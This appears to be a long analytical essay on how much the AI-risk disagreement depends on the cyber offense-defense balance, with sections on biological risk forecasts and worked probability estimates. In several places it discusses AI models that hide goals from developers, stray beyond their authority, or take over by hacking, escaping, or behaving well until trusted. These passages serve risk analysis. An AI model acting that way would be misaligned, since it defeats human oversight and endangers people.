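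More good behavior is unlikely to persuade a committed pessimist, because a deceptive model would behave well too. A method for reading a model's goals from its weights would provide better evidence, especially if it passed a blind trial. One team could train some models to have a hidden goal, and another could try to identify those models without knowing how many there were. If investigators kept succeeding as the models grew more capable, pessimists would have much less reason to think passing a test means nothing. Even then, they could ask whether a goal that a model picked up by itself would be as easy to find as one researchers had planted.

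OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes another kind of evidence. Before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), a developer would have to document why continuing was safe. Ideally this would be a safety case, the structured argument about risk that other dangerous industries use. OpenAI concedes that it is hard to make a safety case as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Pessimists make much the same complaint about learning from weaker models.

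Both camps should give more weight to findings from people outside the company that built the model. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. If such assessors found that a model had hidden a goal during training, kept it after developers tried to remove it and acted on it without prompting, optimists could no longer say that developers find faults and fix them. A weaker warning would be a series of models that each did worse than the last at staying within their authority, despite repeated attempts to correct the problem. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in this respect, but a single decline doesn't establish a trend.

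## Biological risk

Someone could start an epidemic without breaking into a computer, so proof that cyber defenders will win would leave most of the biological danger in place. Defending people against a disease is also harder in several ways than defending a network.

### Why bodies are harder to defend than software

A software company that learns of a flaw can write a fix and send it to millions of machines within days. Protecting people from a new disease takes longer, because it means developing a vaccine, testing it, manufacturing billions of doses and getting them to every country. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Buterin offered the COVID-19 vaccines as an example of how much technology has improved, but even those took most of a year to develop and test.

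Meanwhile the pathogen keeps spreading without further effort from the attacker. Suppose 100 people catch a new disease and cases double every week. If a countermeasure is ready after two weeks, there will be 400 cases by then. If it takes 20 weeks, there will be about 105 million. People would start avoiding each other long before week 20, which would slow the spread. Some malicious programs also copy themselves from machine to machine, but owners can disconnect the machines and restore them from backups.

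*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) adds that repairing life takes deeper understanding than breaking it, and that only the defender has to worry about safety, since a vaccine that injures people is a failure. It also warns against assuming that every pandemic would be as manageable as COVID-19, since researchers had worked on HIV for 40 years without producing a vaccine.

Aveggio and colleagues at RAND compared attack and defense in biology in August 2025. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), a post on Stephen Turner's blog, summarizes the four advantages they found for attackers:

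- Pathogens spread faster than people can develop and distribute vaccines.
- Making a pathogen costs far less than vaccinating the world.
- An attacker can choose one pathogen, while defenders have to prepare for more than 1,500 known ones and for engineered variants.
- An attacker can fail many times and try again, while a single failure of defense could be catastrophic.

The fifth difference favors defenders, because governments and drug companies have more money, better equipment and no need to work in secret. Turner notes that this advantage could shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper and AI makes expertise easier to obtain.

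The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the cyber balance as uncertain but reports that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage. It relies on the same RAND study for the biosecurity claims, so the two documents count as one piece of evidence, and the study lists general considerations rather than measuring the balance. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has also written of an "asymmetry between attack and defense in biology", though *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance, Pt 1* quotes him as adding that future technology could conceivably shift the balance toward defense.

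Most of these arguments apply only once an attacker has a dangerous pathogen. Obtaining one requires equipment, regulated materials and difficult laboratory work, and failure at any stage can end the attempt. A contagious disease may also spread to the attacker's own country, which should deter most governments, though not someone who wants to kill everyone.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

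In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, either deliberately or through an accident such as a laboratory leak. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had reached certain abilities.

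| Assumption | Experts' median risk for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving problems with experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI and on orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

If it stayed constant, an annual risk of 0.3% would add up to about 3% over a decade, and 1.5% to about 14%. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers. Oddly, the estimate rose more for a good score on a written test than for half of all non-experts actually being able to make a virus, so small differences between these figures probably don't mean much.

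The safeguards would require AI companies to keep the weights of leading models private and stop users from tricking the models into giving dangerous help. They would also require companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and what they were buying. Together, they removed about nine-tenths of the increase (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). The published summary doesn't separate the effect of private weights from that of checking DNA orders. A rule against publishing weights also doesn't ensure that companies can protect them from theft.

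Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had already matched them by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the annual risk was now 1.5%.

An epidemic could kill 100,000 people and still be far from causing human extinction. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI help could raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the added probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. That would be a terrible disaster, but humanity has recovered from deadlier epidemics.

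### A test in a real laboratory

Doing well on a virology test is different from doing laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran a trial in mid-2025 in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 6.6% of the internet group completed all three main tasks, compared with 5.2% of the AI group.

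The 77 forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed had expected AI to help considerably. Their median predictions were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the group with AI. Virologists were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters the closest, at 8% and 16%. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimates of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised theirs and the rest made no change. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. (An outbreak here could also qualify by doing $1 trillion of damage.)

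The trial is weaker evidence than it looks from the percentages. If the groups were about equal in size, five people succeeded in one and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The models it tested are also well over a year old. Other studies have found that AI helps more. Scale Labs' *LLM Novice Uplift* found that novices with AI beat trained experts on several computer-based biosecurity tests. International experts who met in London in April 2026 also warned that AI was lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

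Parry and colleagues also asked how the forecast would change if a later trial found that AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%. In that case, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. Such evidence about laboratory skill would change biological forecasts much more than most news about hacking could.

### Buterin's defenses and Kokotajlo's reply

Buterin proposes meeting the long list of possible pathogens with defenses that work against nearly all of them. Filters and ultraviolet lamps can clean the air in buildings whatever the virus. Sensors could detect a person's infection within hours, or identify a genetic sequence that nobody has seen before, which would make it hard for a disease to spread around the world unnoticed. Treatments could also strengthen the immune system in general.

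Buterin gives rough figures for the effect on airborne diseases. Cleaner air might cut transmission to a quarter, prompt warnings to infected people might cut it to a third of that, and even a simple boost to immunity in the airways might reduce it by another factor of 1.5:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

An epidemic shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 people if nobody is immune, so an eighteenfold reduction would just about stop it. Buterin's full range is a tenfold to twentyfold reduction, and tenfold would not be enough.

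The reduction also depends on how widely people install the equipment. Suppose clean air reaches only the places where half of all infections happen. Overall transmission then falls to 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.25), or 62.5% of what it was, a reduction by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4. The total reduction drops from a factor of 18 to about 7.

Computer security matters to part of this plan. A simple air filter keeps working when hackers take down a network, but a system that warns infected people might not. Without the warnings, the eighteenfold reduction becomes sixfold. If each infected person would otherwise infect ten others, an eighteenfold reduction leaves 0.56 new infections per case and the epidemic ends, while a sixfold reduction leaves 1.67 and it can grow. This is why one of Buterin's conditions is that the AI can't hack everyone's defenses.

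Buterin concedes that an all-out biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous, and that the argument doesn't cover mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. In the 2024 interview, Buterin put the overall chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8% or 9%, which is not close to the skeptics' figure.

Kokotajlo's main objection is still that nobody in AI 2027 has a trustworthy AI to build these defenses, though he accepts that slower AI progress would leave more time for this work. Most of their disagreement is therefore about alignment and timing, so settling the question of hacking would not resolve it.

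Buterin and Kokotajlo also disagree about how far to rely on protecting everyone. Buterin prefers this to hunting down attackers, because an AI could turn a powerful surveillance system against the people it was meant to protect. Kokotajlo replies that the choice should depend on the threat. He points out that society deals with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor isn't practical.

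In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky raises the simpler objection that people often fail to build defenses even when they can. He points out that COVID-19 did not end research that makes viruses more dangerous or lead to massive investment in defenses against the next pandemic. This is a serious problem for Buterin's plan, because air filters help only if somebody pays for them before the attack. The objection applies just as much to an attack by human terrorists.

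### Stolen models and free ones

Strong security at AI laboratories would make it harder for terrorists to steal a private model that is good at biology and remove its safeguards. The International AI Safety Report found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025.

Terrorists could also wait for an open-weight model, which might take only months. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found the strongest safeguards in a handful of private models and concluded that those safeguards offer little practical security if equally capable open models will answer the same questions.

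Specialized biological AI tools, such as programs that design proteins, are even easier to get. The International AI Safety Report cites one study in which 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. In another, only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. Drug companies already restrict access to many of their tools and data, so the greater concern is what universities and research institutes publish, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Better network security can't protect tools and data that their developers publish openly.

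### Whether a cyber crisis would come first

Hacking could also affect biological risk by frightening governments into action. Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that people will be scared by AI hacking before AI bioterrorism. He expects this because AI is improving especially fast at programming, hacking doesn't require laboratory supplies, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. Governments would then have to decide how to control dangerous AI while the main threat was still to computers. Some regulation might already be in place by the time AI could help produce biological weapons.

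If Alexander is right, learning that cyber attackers have the advantage could lead someone to lower their estimate of biological risk. The order of events in 2026 partly supports the argument, since AI agents broke into real companies while the only large laboratory trial had found no benefit to novices from the previous summer's models. However, o3 had already matched virologists on their written test a year before Mythos Preview drew attention to AI hacking.

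Regulation is also far from certain to follow, or to cover biological risk. Alexander expected governments to pressure developers of open models, but Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training data, as Moonshot did, wouldn't by itself make the model less helpful to someone making a biological virus. Rules on testing models before release or protecting their weights would do more to reduce biological risk, because they apply whatever the model is good at.

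A cyber crisis could even increase biological risk. Alexander thinks it would weaken the case for pausing AI, since Americans would fear falling behind an army of Chinese AI hackers. A faster AI race could bring dangerous biological abilities sooner and leave less time to build defenses.

### How much of the biological estimate stays put

The Forecasting Research Institute's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the risk of a major epidemic depends on hacking. Suppose the annual risk is 1.25% if terrorists can get a capable model without safeguards and 0.4% if they can't. Suppose also that they have a 20% chance of getting a stolen model if cyber attackers have the advantage, and 2% if defenders do. The effect of hacking on the risk then depends on whether terrorists can get such a model another way, such as by downloading it. The chances of theft and of the other routes are invented,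 and the example treats them as independent.

| Chance of getting a model without theft | Annual risk if cyber attackers have the advantage | Annual risk if cyber defenders do |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, because developers publish capable models | 0.98% | 0.92% |
| 5%, because governments prevent it | 0.60% | 0.46% |

After cyber defenders win, about 94% of the higher estimate remains in the top row and about 76% in the bottom row. The true shares are probably higher, because the example attributes the safeguards' entire effect to models being private. Some of that effect comes from checks on DNA orders, which work even if a model has leaked.

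The table also shows how much a cyber crisis could affect the risk, which would be 0.60% if attackers' success led governments to stop the publication of dangerous models and 0.92% if defenders won and governments saw no reason to act.

These figures are for epidemics started by people. In the 2023 study, the concerned participants attributed much more of the extinction risk to AI acting on its own than to human misuse, so a pessimist who worries about biological risk may mostly be worried about an AI takeover. Hacking matters more in a takeover, since an AI that could disable disease monitoring everywhere would remove part of the defense Buterin describes. But an AI that people already trusted with laboratories or defenses wouldn't need to hack anything. The skeptics most wanted to know whether any technology could kill everyone, and they would learn almost nothing about that from finding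 out whether cyber offense or defense has the advantage.

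## A worked estimate of how much of the gap cyber explains

In 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues asked forecasters how AI might cause extinction, but not whether it would need to hack anything. So any estimate of how much of the whole disagreement depends on hacking has to use invented numbers.

Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at 20%, and an optimist puts it at 1%. The pessimist's figure matches the concerned group's final median in that study, and the optimist's is high for a skeptic but within that group's range. The two people divide their estimates as follows, in percentage points:

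| Pathway | Needs hacking | Pessimist | Optimist | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover without hacking | No | 9 | 0.2 | 8.8 |
| Takeover that needs hacking | Yes | 5 | 0.15 | 4.85 |
| Biological attack without stolen weights | No | 2 | 0.35 | 1.65 |
| Biological attack with stolen weights | Yes | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Cyberattack by people | Yes | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Other | No | 2 | 0.15 | 1.85 |
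| Total | | 20 | 1 | 19 |

The cyber-dependent share of the pessimist's estimate is 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 points, or 35% of the total. The optimist's is 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.3 points, or 30%. The largest part of the gap, 8.8 points, comes from takeovers in which the AI never has to break into anything.

Many other divisions would give the same totals. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) builds well-known people's estimates of doom from four component probabilities, and notes that scenarios with the same total can have very different consequences for growth and welfare. Similarly, two people could both estimate a 20% chance of doom, with two of those percentage points depending on hacking for one person and 18 for the other.

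The calculation makes three assumptions:

- Each possible catastrophe belongs to only one pathway.
- Attackers who can't hack their way in don't try another route.
- Learning which side wins in cyberspace teaches neither person anything about AI in general.

### The estimates after each answer

Suppose the defense-favoring outcome removes 80% of the cyber-dependent share. Some risk remains because a few attackers might still do lasting harm through less important systems that nobody has secured. The new estimates, in percent, are:

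pessimist: 20 − (0.8 × 7) = 14.4

optimist: 1 − (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.76

Their estimates if offense wins depend on how likely each person thought that was, because today's estimate has to be the weighted average of the two later ones. Suppose the pessimist gives the defense-favoring outcome a 30% chance and the optimist gives it 70%. Then:

pessimist: (20 − 0.3 × 14.4) ÷ 0.7 = 22.4

optimist: (1 − 0.7 × 0.76) ÷ 0.3 = 1.56

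| | Pessimist | Optimist | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20% | 1% | 19 |
| Defense wins | 14.4% | 0.76% | 13.6 |
| Offense wins | 22.4% | 1.56% | 20.8 |

The gap shrinks by a little over a quarter if both people see proof that defenders will win, and it widens if they see proof that attackers will. Both become less worried in the first case and more worried in the second, rather than meeting in the middle, and the pessimist moves further each time. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the same pattern for the question that narrowed the gap most in their study.

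The gap widens here however much the optimist's estimate depends on cyber. Someone at 1% who gives the offense-favoring outcome a 30% chance can rise by at most 2.3 points if it happens, while the pessimist rises by 2.4.

The gap looks different as a ratio. The pessimist's estimate is 20 times the optimist's today, and would be 19 times if defense wins and 14 times if offense wins. The ratio falls most if offense wins because the optimist's estimate grows by more than half while the pessimist's grows by an eighth, but the two estimates would still be more than 20 points apart.

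### What each person expects to happen

Before the answer arrives, the two people expect different things from it. Each can average the two possible gaps using their own probabilities:

pessimist: (0.3 × 13.64) + (0.7 × 20.84) = 18.7 points

optimist: (0.7 × 13.64) + (0.3 × 20.84) = 15.8 points

The pessimist and the optimist each expect the other's estimate to change on average, but not their own. The pessimist expects the optimist's estimate to rise to an average of 1.32%, and the optimist expects the pessimist's to fall to an average of 16.8%. If they gave the defense-favoring outcome the same probability, both would expect the gap to stay at 19 points.

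Most of today's 19-point gap comes from disagreement about what would happen after either side won, rather than about which side will win. If the pessimist accepted the optimist's 70% and changed nothing else, their estimate would fall to 16.8% and the gap would shrink by 3.2 points. If the optimist accepted the pessimist's 30% instead, the gap would shrink by only 0.3 points.

For hacking to explain the whole gap, optimists and pessimists would have to agree on how likely catastrophe is if attackers win and if defenders win, and disagree only about which side will win. Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example in which Alice and Bob disagree in this way about whether AI will cause explosive economic growth by 2030. Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% if the growth happened and less than 1% if it didn't. Alice gives the growth a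 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so finding out whether it happens would remove nearly all of their disagreement. If the disagreement over hacking worked the same way, the optimist would have to be almost certain that defenders will win.

The value of information (VOI) of the cyber question is about 0.9% of the maximum for the pessimist and 1.1% for the optimist. In the 2023 study, each person's best question typically had a higher VOI, with a median of 5.3% of the maximum among concerned participants and 9.5% among skeptics. Although a third of the pessimist's risk depends on hacking, the cyber question has a low VOI because either answer leaves most of the pessimist's uncertainty in place.

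The question is better at reducing the disagreement between the two people. If we combine their probabilities as the study did, each outcome has an even chance, and the expected gap is 17.2 points, about 9% less than today. That is roughly twice the reduction expected from the study's best question. But the comparison favors the cyber question, because it assumes a complete answer about the future balance of offense and defense, while the study's questions were about events that people could observe by 2030.

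### When a defensive answer would halve the gap

The result is most sensitive to how much of the pessimist's estimate depends on hacking and how much of that risk strong defenses remove. The next table shows the gap, in percentage points, after defenders win. It keeps the pessimist's total at 20%, the optimist's total at 1%, and the optimist's cyber-dependent share at 30%.

| Pessimist's cyber-dependent share | Defenses remove 50% of it | Defenses remove 80% | Defenses remove all of it |
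|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.2 | 17.6 | 17.3 |
| 35% | 15.7 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| 60% | 13.2 | 9.6 | 7.3 |
| 90% | 10.2 | 4.8 | 1.3 |

Even if defenders removed all of the cyber-dependent risk in the original example, the two people would still be 12.3 points apart. Halving the gap means reducing it to 9.5 points. If defenses remove 80% of the risk that depends on hacking, the share s that the pessimist would need is:

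20 × (1 − 0.8 × s) − 0.76 = 9.5, so s = 0.61

About 60% of the pessimist's risk would have to depend on hacking. One way to reach that share is to move five of the nine points assigned to takeover without hacking to takeover that requires hacking.

A pessimist with that division expects people to distrust a misaligned AI and keep it away from weapons and laboratories, so it would have to break into them. This person thinks the most likely disaster would begin with an escape or a sudden attack.

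A pessimist who expects people to hand control to AI, as in AI 2027, could attribute only 10% of the risk they see to hacking and still be just as worried.

Public arguments give some idea of which kind is more common. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used AI models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Most of the arguments were about loss of control. The main one, from 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans, and another was that technology would outpace human oversight. Either could happen with or without hacking, so we can't infer anyone's cyber-dependent share from these arguments, but they give little reason to think that most pessimists are close to 60%. One guest, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, contrasts extinction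 with cybersecurity failures, which he says people can recover from.

### Catastrophes that fit more than one pathway

Real catastrophes wouldn't divide as neatly as the rows of the table. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe (at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) within five years if nobody took additional precautions. Those chances add up to at least 180%, so the risks can't be mutually exclusive. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, fits both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Saeri and colleagues warn that the outcomes are probably correlated, and that their figures don't give the chance of at least one catastrophe.

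Forecasters have a similar problem separating AI from other dangers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if AI progress is rapid. Those who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others considered the main non-AI dangers substantial risks in themselves. Hacking could be just as hard to separate from the rest of AI risk, since nearly every modern institution runs on computers.

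A workable rule is to call a catastrophe cyber-dependent only if strong defenses would have prevented it. This can change the result in either direction:

- Suppose that in two of the pessimist's five points for takeover that needs hacking, the AI does hack its way to power but could have won by persuasion instead. The cyber-dependent share falls from seven points to five, and the estimate after defenders win is 16% instead of 14.4%.
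- Suppose instead that two of the nine points for takeover without hacking come from a race that stolen weights have kept close, as in AI 2027. Those points now depend on hacking, even though the AI itself breaks into nothing. The share rises to nine points, and the estimate after defenders win is 12.8%.

### Attackers who switch to another route

Blocking one kind of attack may lead attackers to choose another. Enders and Sandler (1993) studied international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and found that airport metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. A later review of such research, summarized on the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions website, found that attacks other than hijackings rose significantly after airports tightened security, and that there was no statistically significant effect on the total number of attacks. Counting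 only the hijackings prevented would therefore exaggerate the benefit of the security, though these findings don't prove that it achieved nothing overall.

The original example makes that mistake, because it treats every catastrophe that strong cyber defense blocks as one that never happens. Suppose half of the blocked risk returns through other routes. Defenders then remove 2.8 points from the pessimist's estimate instead of 5.6, and 0.12 from the optimist's instead of 0.24:

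pessimist: 20 − 2.8 = 17.2

optimist: 1 − 0.12 = 0.88

The gap after defenders win is 16.3 points instead of 13.6. In this case, no cyber-dependent share could halve the original gap, because even if all of the pessimist's risk depended on hacking, their estimate would fall only to 12%, leaving a gap of 11.1 points.

How much risk returns depends on the attacker. Most of the risk from terrorists with stolen weights could come back, because they can wait for an open model. A group that wants to shut down power grids has fewer good alternatives, because bombing substations in dozens of countries takes far more people than hacking them. A misaligned AI that can't break out could behave well until people give it more authority. That would take longer than hacking and leave more time for someone to discover its goals, so some of those takeovers would fail.

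Enders and Sandler also found that some kinds of attack are complements, so stopping one can reduce another. For example, an AI might need to hack disease monitoring systems before releasing a pathogen, or an escaped AI might rent computers with money it stole by hacking. In such cases, strong cyber defense would prevent more catastrophes than estimated in the table. But switching is probably the stronger effect for the pessimist's largest cyber-dependent pathway. Unlike a hijacker, who may give up when faced with a metal detector, a misaligned AI that fails to break into a network would still have the same goal and might have years to find another way.

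## Whether beliefs about hacking follow from beliefs about superhuman AI

The worked estimate assumed that learning who wins in cyberspace would not change the pessimist's view of AI in general. That assumption fails for anyone who expects AI to be far better than people at everything and therefore expects attackers to win. For them, proof that defenders will win would be surprising evidence about AI in general, and their estimate could fall well below 14.4%.

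### Three ways the beliefs could be connected

People can believe that attackers will win for reasons unrelated to superhuman AI. A security engineer who has spent twenty years watching companies leave old software unpatched may believe it and have no opinion about superintelligence.

The belief that AI will be good at hacking can also follow from a belief about its general capability. If AI will far exceed humans at every mental task, and hacking is a mental task, AI will presumably be able to break into systems that people have secured.

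Both views can also come from a third belief. Someone who expects AI to advance very fast may conclude that superhuman AI is near and that defenders won't be ready for it. Someone who thinks society adapts slowly may expect it to neglect both network security and AI safety.

These connections predict different reactions to the same news:

| Why the person expects attackers to win | If thousands of small utilities fix their security within a year | If AI makes a surprising advance in pure mathematics |
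|---|---|---|
| Independent premise about software | Becomes more hopeful about hacking only | Keeps the same view of hacking |
| AI will far exceed humans | Changes little, since a superhuman AI would get past ordinary fixes | Becomes surer that attackers will win |
| AI advances fast | Changes little | Expects superhuman AI sooner and defenders to be less ready |
| Society adapts slowly | Becomes more hopeful about hacking and other dangers, such as epidemics | Changes little |

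Some beliefs in the argument over AI 2027 affect views of both hacking and superhuman AI. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky asks people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead where he can find an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody built it beforehand. His question is about how late people prepare for trouble, not about software flaws or superintelligence, and it applies to power grids as much as to mental health. Buterin acknowledges that he expects slower progress than the scenario describes, and says the case for defense gets stronger the longer AI takes. Kokotajlo agrees, so part of their disagreement about defense comes from different expectations of how soon AI will advance.

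To test how much of their disagreement about hacking comes from the third belief, two people could both suppose that vastly superhuman AI arrives in 2045 and no earlier. If they then agreed about hacking, their original disagreement was about how soon such AI would arrive.

### The case that hacking stands in for intelligence

Gavin Runeblade, another commenter under Kokotajlo's post, suspects that any discussion of how a superintelligence would attack is a "proxy argument" about whether it will be much smarter than humans. If so, the larger the gap in intelligence people expect, the more plausible they should find hacking, biological attack and persuasion alike, even before studying any of them.

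The two main participants fit this pattern. Kokotajlo thinks offense generally beats defense "in the relevant sense, for AI-related stuff", a much broader claim than one about software. Buterin doubts all three routes, but he has a separate reason for each, such as air filters against disease and better-tested code against hackers. Kokotajlo accepts that a friendly AI of similar power could foil any particular attack, so his view depends on who has the strongest AI as well as on how clever it is.

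Demski argues that a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any a human can name. If so, hacking matters even less, because it is only an example of a plan and the conclusion doesn't depend on whether it would work. Someone who accepts this argument should expect proof of strong cyber defense to leave their estimate almost unchanged.

If proof that attackers will win would raise pessimists' estimate of the risk of catastrophe, proof that defenders will win must lower it. They can't consistently treat every AI break-in as a reason for more worry and also maintain that unbreakable computers wouldn't reassure them.

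Demski's argument is strong against a list of blocked attacks but weaker against a general guarantee. A machine-checked proof that a program can never make a certain kind of memory error rules out every exploit that needs that error, including those nobody has imagined. The defense-favoring outcome is such a guarantee, because it covers attackers who are better at hacking than any human. The AI's unknown plan would have to work without breaking into the protected systems.

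### Specialists who favored attackers before advanced AI

Many people became pessimistic about computer security without thinking about superhuman AI. Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, write that the balance "has long skewed towards the attackers". The usual reasons already applied before any AI could write a working program: companies rush products out and leave security for later, nobody has time to clean up decades-old code, and an attacker may need only one opening.

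Schneier, Adkins and Evron fear that AI will tip the balance further toward attackers, but their argument doesn't require an AI that surpasses people at everything. They think an AI agent is useful to an attacker if it excels in just one of speed, scale, scope and sophistication. For example, a program as skilled as an average criminal could do great damage by attacking ten thousand companies in one night.

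They also say that nobody knows how much AI will help each side, and they describe a way defenders could benefit. At first, AI makes it easier for researchers to find flaws. Organizations then search for flaws routinely, and software makers search during development so that they can fix flaws before release. Finally, customers use AI to patch the software they bought without waiting for its maker. This last step would bring new problems, such as who is liable when a customer's patch breaks something.

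A belief that rests on reasons like these can change when the facts about software change. After Mozilla used AI to find hundreds of flaws in Firefox, Schneier agreed that the technology favors defenders who can patch quickly. Someone can also be pessimistic about hacking without being pessimistic about humanity's future. Saxe thinks skilled teams can already break into any organization they want, yet he had seen no crisis by July 2026.

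The specialists show that someone can think attackers have the advantage without expecting superhuman AI, but not how AI pessimists came to the same view. A pessimist may cite old code and slow patching but have been convinced by something else. To find out, one could ask whether they would be less worried if companies fixed those problems.

### The premise missing between intelligence and attack

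People who say a superhuman AI could break into anything usually imagine it facing human defenders. If the defenders have an equally good AI, the attacker's ability doesn't determine who wins. In the flaw-finding model with 100 flaws, the number the attacker can use falls from 25 to about one when both sides go from finding half of the flaws to finding 99%. If only the attacker improves, that number rises to about 50.

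Getting from superhuman ability to an advantage for attackers therefore takes at least one more premise:

- **Unequal access.** Attackers have better AI than the defenders of the systems that matter.
- **A lead in time.** Both sides eventually get the same AI, but attackers can do lasting harm before defenders have used theirs.
- **Flaws that never run out.** However good the search becomes, there is always something left to exploit.

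Access can be unequal even when defenders have a powerful AI. In AI 2027, defenders have the best AIs in the world but can't trust them, so offense's advantage depends on an assumption about alignment. Kokotajlo also worries about friendly AIs being six months behind, which adds the assumption that attackers have a head start. Two people could therefore both expect vastly superhuman AI and still disagree about hacking if one expects a single untrustworthy group of AIs to be in charge and the other expects many competitors.

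The supply of flaws depends on how quickly people create them as well as on how well AI finds them. Suppose programmers add 100 flaws a week and defenders take an average of two weeks to find and fix each one. At any moment about 200 are open:

100 flaws a week × 2 weeks = 200

If AI lets programmers write ten times as much code with the same density of flaws, and lets defenders fix each flaw ten times faster, the number of unfixed flaws stays at 200. Defenders gain only if AI improves the quality of new code or speeds up repairs more than it speeds up programming. A superhuman AI might well write code with fewer flaws, so the assumption that the density stays the same gets harder to defend as the AI gets better.

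Inferring an attackers' advantage directly from superhuman intelligence skips this step. The conclusion may still be right, since a lead of a few months is common in AI and many organizations take longer than that to change anything. But the argument then depends on how long the lead is and how slowly organizations change, so evidence about either should be able to change the conclusion.

### Optimists who expect slow progress

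Confidence in defense can depend just as much on a view about AI's capability. Someone who thinks AI will remain an ordinary tool may conclude that defenders will have years to adjust and will therefore keep up, as they have with earlier technologies. Barten observes that many unworried people are unimpressed by AI, which suggests that this reasoning is fairly common.

This inference is also incomplete, because slow progress gives attackers time too and helps defenders only if they use theirs. Computer security changed fairly gradually for decades before AI, and Schneier, Adkins and Evron think attackers were ahead for much of that time. Hackers were still getting into small American water systems through default and weak passwords in July 2026. To be confident in defense, an optimist needs reasons to think that organizations will act on what they learn. Tabarrok's history of stable balances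 is one such reason, and it would still be a reason, though a weaker one, if AI progress turned out to be fast.

Maschmeyer's optimism about defense depends more directly on AI's limits, because it rests partly on the claim that current AI is bad at deception. An AI that could reliably fool an alert security team would remove much of the support for that optimism. Bobby Holley of Mozilla, by contrast, is optimistic because AI has become so good at finding flaws. A much more capable model should therefore make someone with Maschmeyer's view less confident in defense and someone with Holley's more confident.

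### A new attack on lattice cryptography

Cryptography offers a recent example of a belief about security that follows from a belief about AI's general intelligence. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that people believe are too hard to solve, but nobody has proved this for most of them. An AI that is very good at mathematics might find a shortcut, which would threaten security even if every program using the encryption were free of flaws. Pimpale (2026) warned of this in September in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*.

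An earlier sign of this came in July, when Anthropic published an attack that Claude Mythos found on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, explains that the attack roughly halves HAWK's security measured in bits. Each bit doubles an attacker's work, so a scheme with 128 bits of security would drop to 64 bits, reducing the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64. Nobody was using HAWK yet, and its designers could restore the lost security by doubling the key size, though that would undo the efficiency that made it attractive. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, was especially concerned that the model had found the attack by combining well-known tools, as human experts could have done, without inventing fundamentally new mathematics.

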